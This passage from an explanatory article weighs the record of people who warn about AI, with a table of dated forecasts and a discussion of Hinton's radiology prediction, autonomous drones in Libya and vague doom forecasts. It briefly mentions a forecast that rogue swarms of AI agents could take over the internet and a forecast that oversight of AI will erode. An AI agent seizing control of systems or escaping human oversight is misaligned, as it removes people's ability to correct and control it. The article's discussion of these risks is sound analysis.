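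Without the warnings, spending might have been even higher, or it could just as easily have been lower, and there is no way to find out. Barrett cites the columnist Brian Merchant's idea of "doom marketing", that executives talk up the dangers of AI because a technology that could end the world also sounds worth buying. Musk helped to found OpenAI, now one of the industry's leading companies, partly because he was afraid of what others might build.

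ITIF's worry that warnings about AI would reduce public research funding is harder to settle. A fair test would compare government AI budgets with what they would have been if Musk had not likened developing AI to summoning a demon, and no such comparison exists.

### The warners' own forecasts

The people who warn about AI have made dated forecasts too, and some have already expired. Their record is also mixed.

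| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome by December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, 1996 | The singularity arrives in 2021 | Wrong, and withdrawn long before the date |
| Stephen Hawking, 2015 | Machines may overtake humans within 100 years | Open until 2115 |
| Open letter on autonomous weapons, 2015 | Weapons that choose their own targets are feasible within years, not decades | Broadly right |
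| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning will outdo radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten | Wrong about the profession |
| Yuval Noah Harari and Tristan Harris, 2023 | Humans might no longer run the US presidential race by 2028 | Open until 2028 |
| Dario Amodei, 2025 | Unemployment could reach 10–20% within one to five years | Open until 2030 |
| AISI, May 2026 | Oversight of AI is likely to erode | Borne out by December |
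| Dario Amodei, September 2026 | A rogue swarm of agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months | Open until September 2027 |
| Jacob Coxon, 2026 | AI might wipe out humanity before the end of the decade | Open until 2030 |
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | Over 10% chance of human extinction within a decade | Open until 2036 |

Hinton's mistake is the most instructive. In 2016 he said that people "should stop training radiologists now". Software did become good at reading scans, but hospitals kept hiring radiologists. Lohr (2025), in the New York Times article *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon*, reported that the Mayo Clinic had 55% more radiologists than in 2016, and Hinton conceded that he had been too sweeping. He was fairly accurate about the technology but misjudged the job, since radiologists also talk to patients, advise other doctors and take responsibility for the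 diagnosis. His mistake is a reason for caution about AI executives' forecasts of sudden unemployment.

The weapons letter's main prediction, that the technology would arrive within years, was more accurate. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used drones programmed to attack without a data link to their operators. It is still unclear whether the drones chose human targets on their own, but the technology had arrived within about five years of the letter.

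Hawking's 2014 forecast that AI would redesign itself faster and faster is becoming testable. Anthropic says that AI leads over a quarter of its research, which is a step toward what Hawking described. But people still run the company and approve the work, and faster research is not yet a runaway process.

Like ITIF, people who warn about AI often word their forecasts vaguely. Harari and Harris wrote that humans "might" no longer run the 2028 US presidential race, so they could claim to be right whatever happens. At ITIF's 2015 debate, the panellists' estimates of when superhuman machines would arrive ranged from five to 150 years. The five-year estimate had proved wrong by 2020, but most of the range can't be tested for decades.

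Another problem with extinction forecasts is that nobody could ever confirm one, so Coxon's can only fail or remain open. Smaller forecasts are therefore more useful for judging who understands the technology. Amodei's is the next to expire, in September 2027. It applies only if a more capable swarm has the same faults as the July agents, so a quiet year could mean that he exaggerated the danger or that companies fixed the faults in time. Outsiders would need to see what the companies' own tests had found to tell which, and Anthropic has promised to let them see its results.
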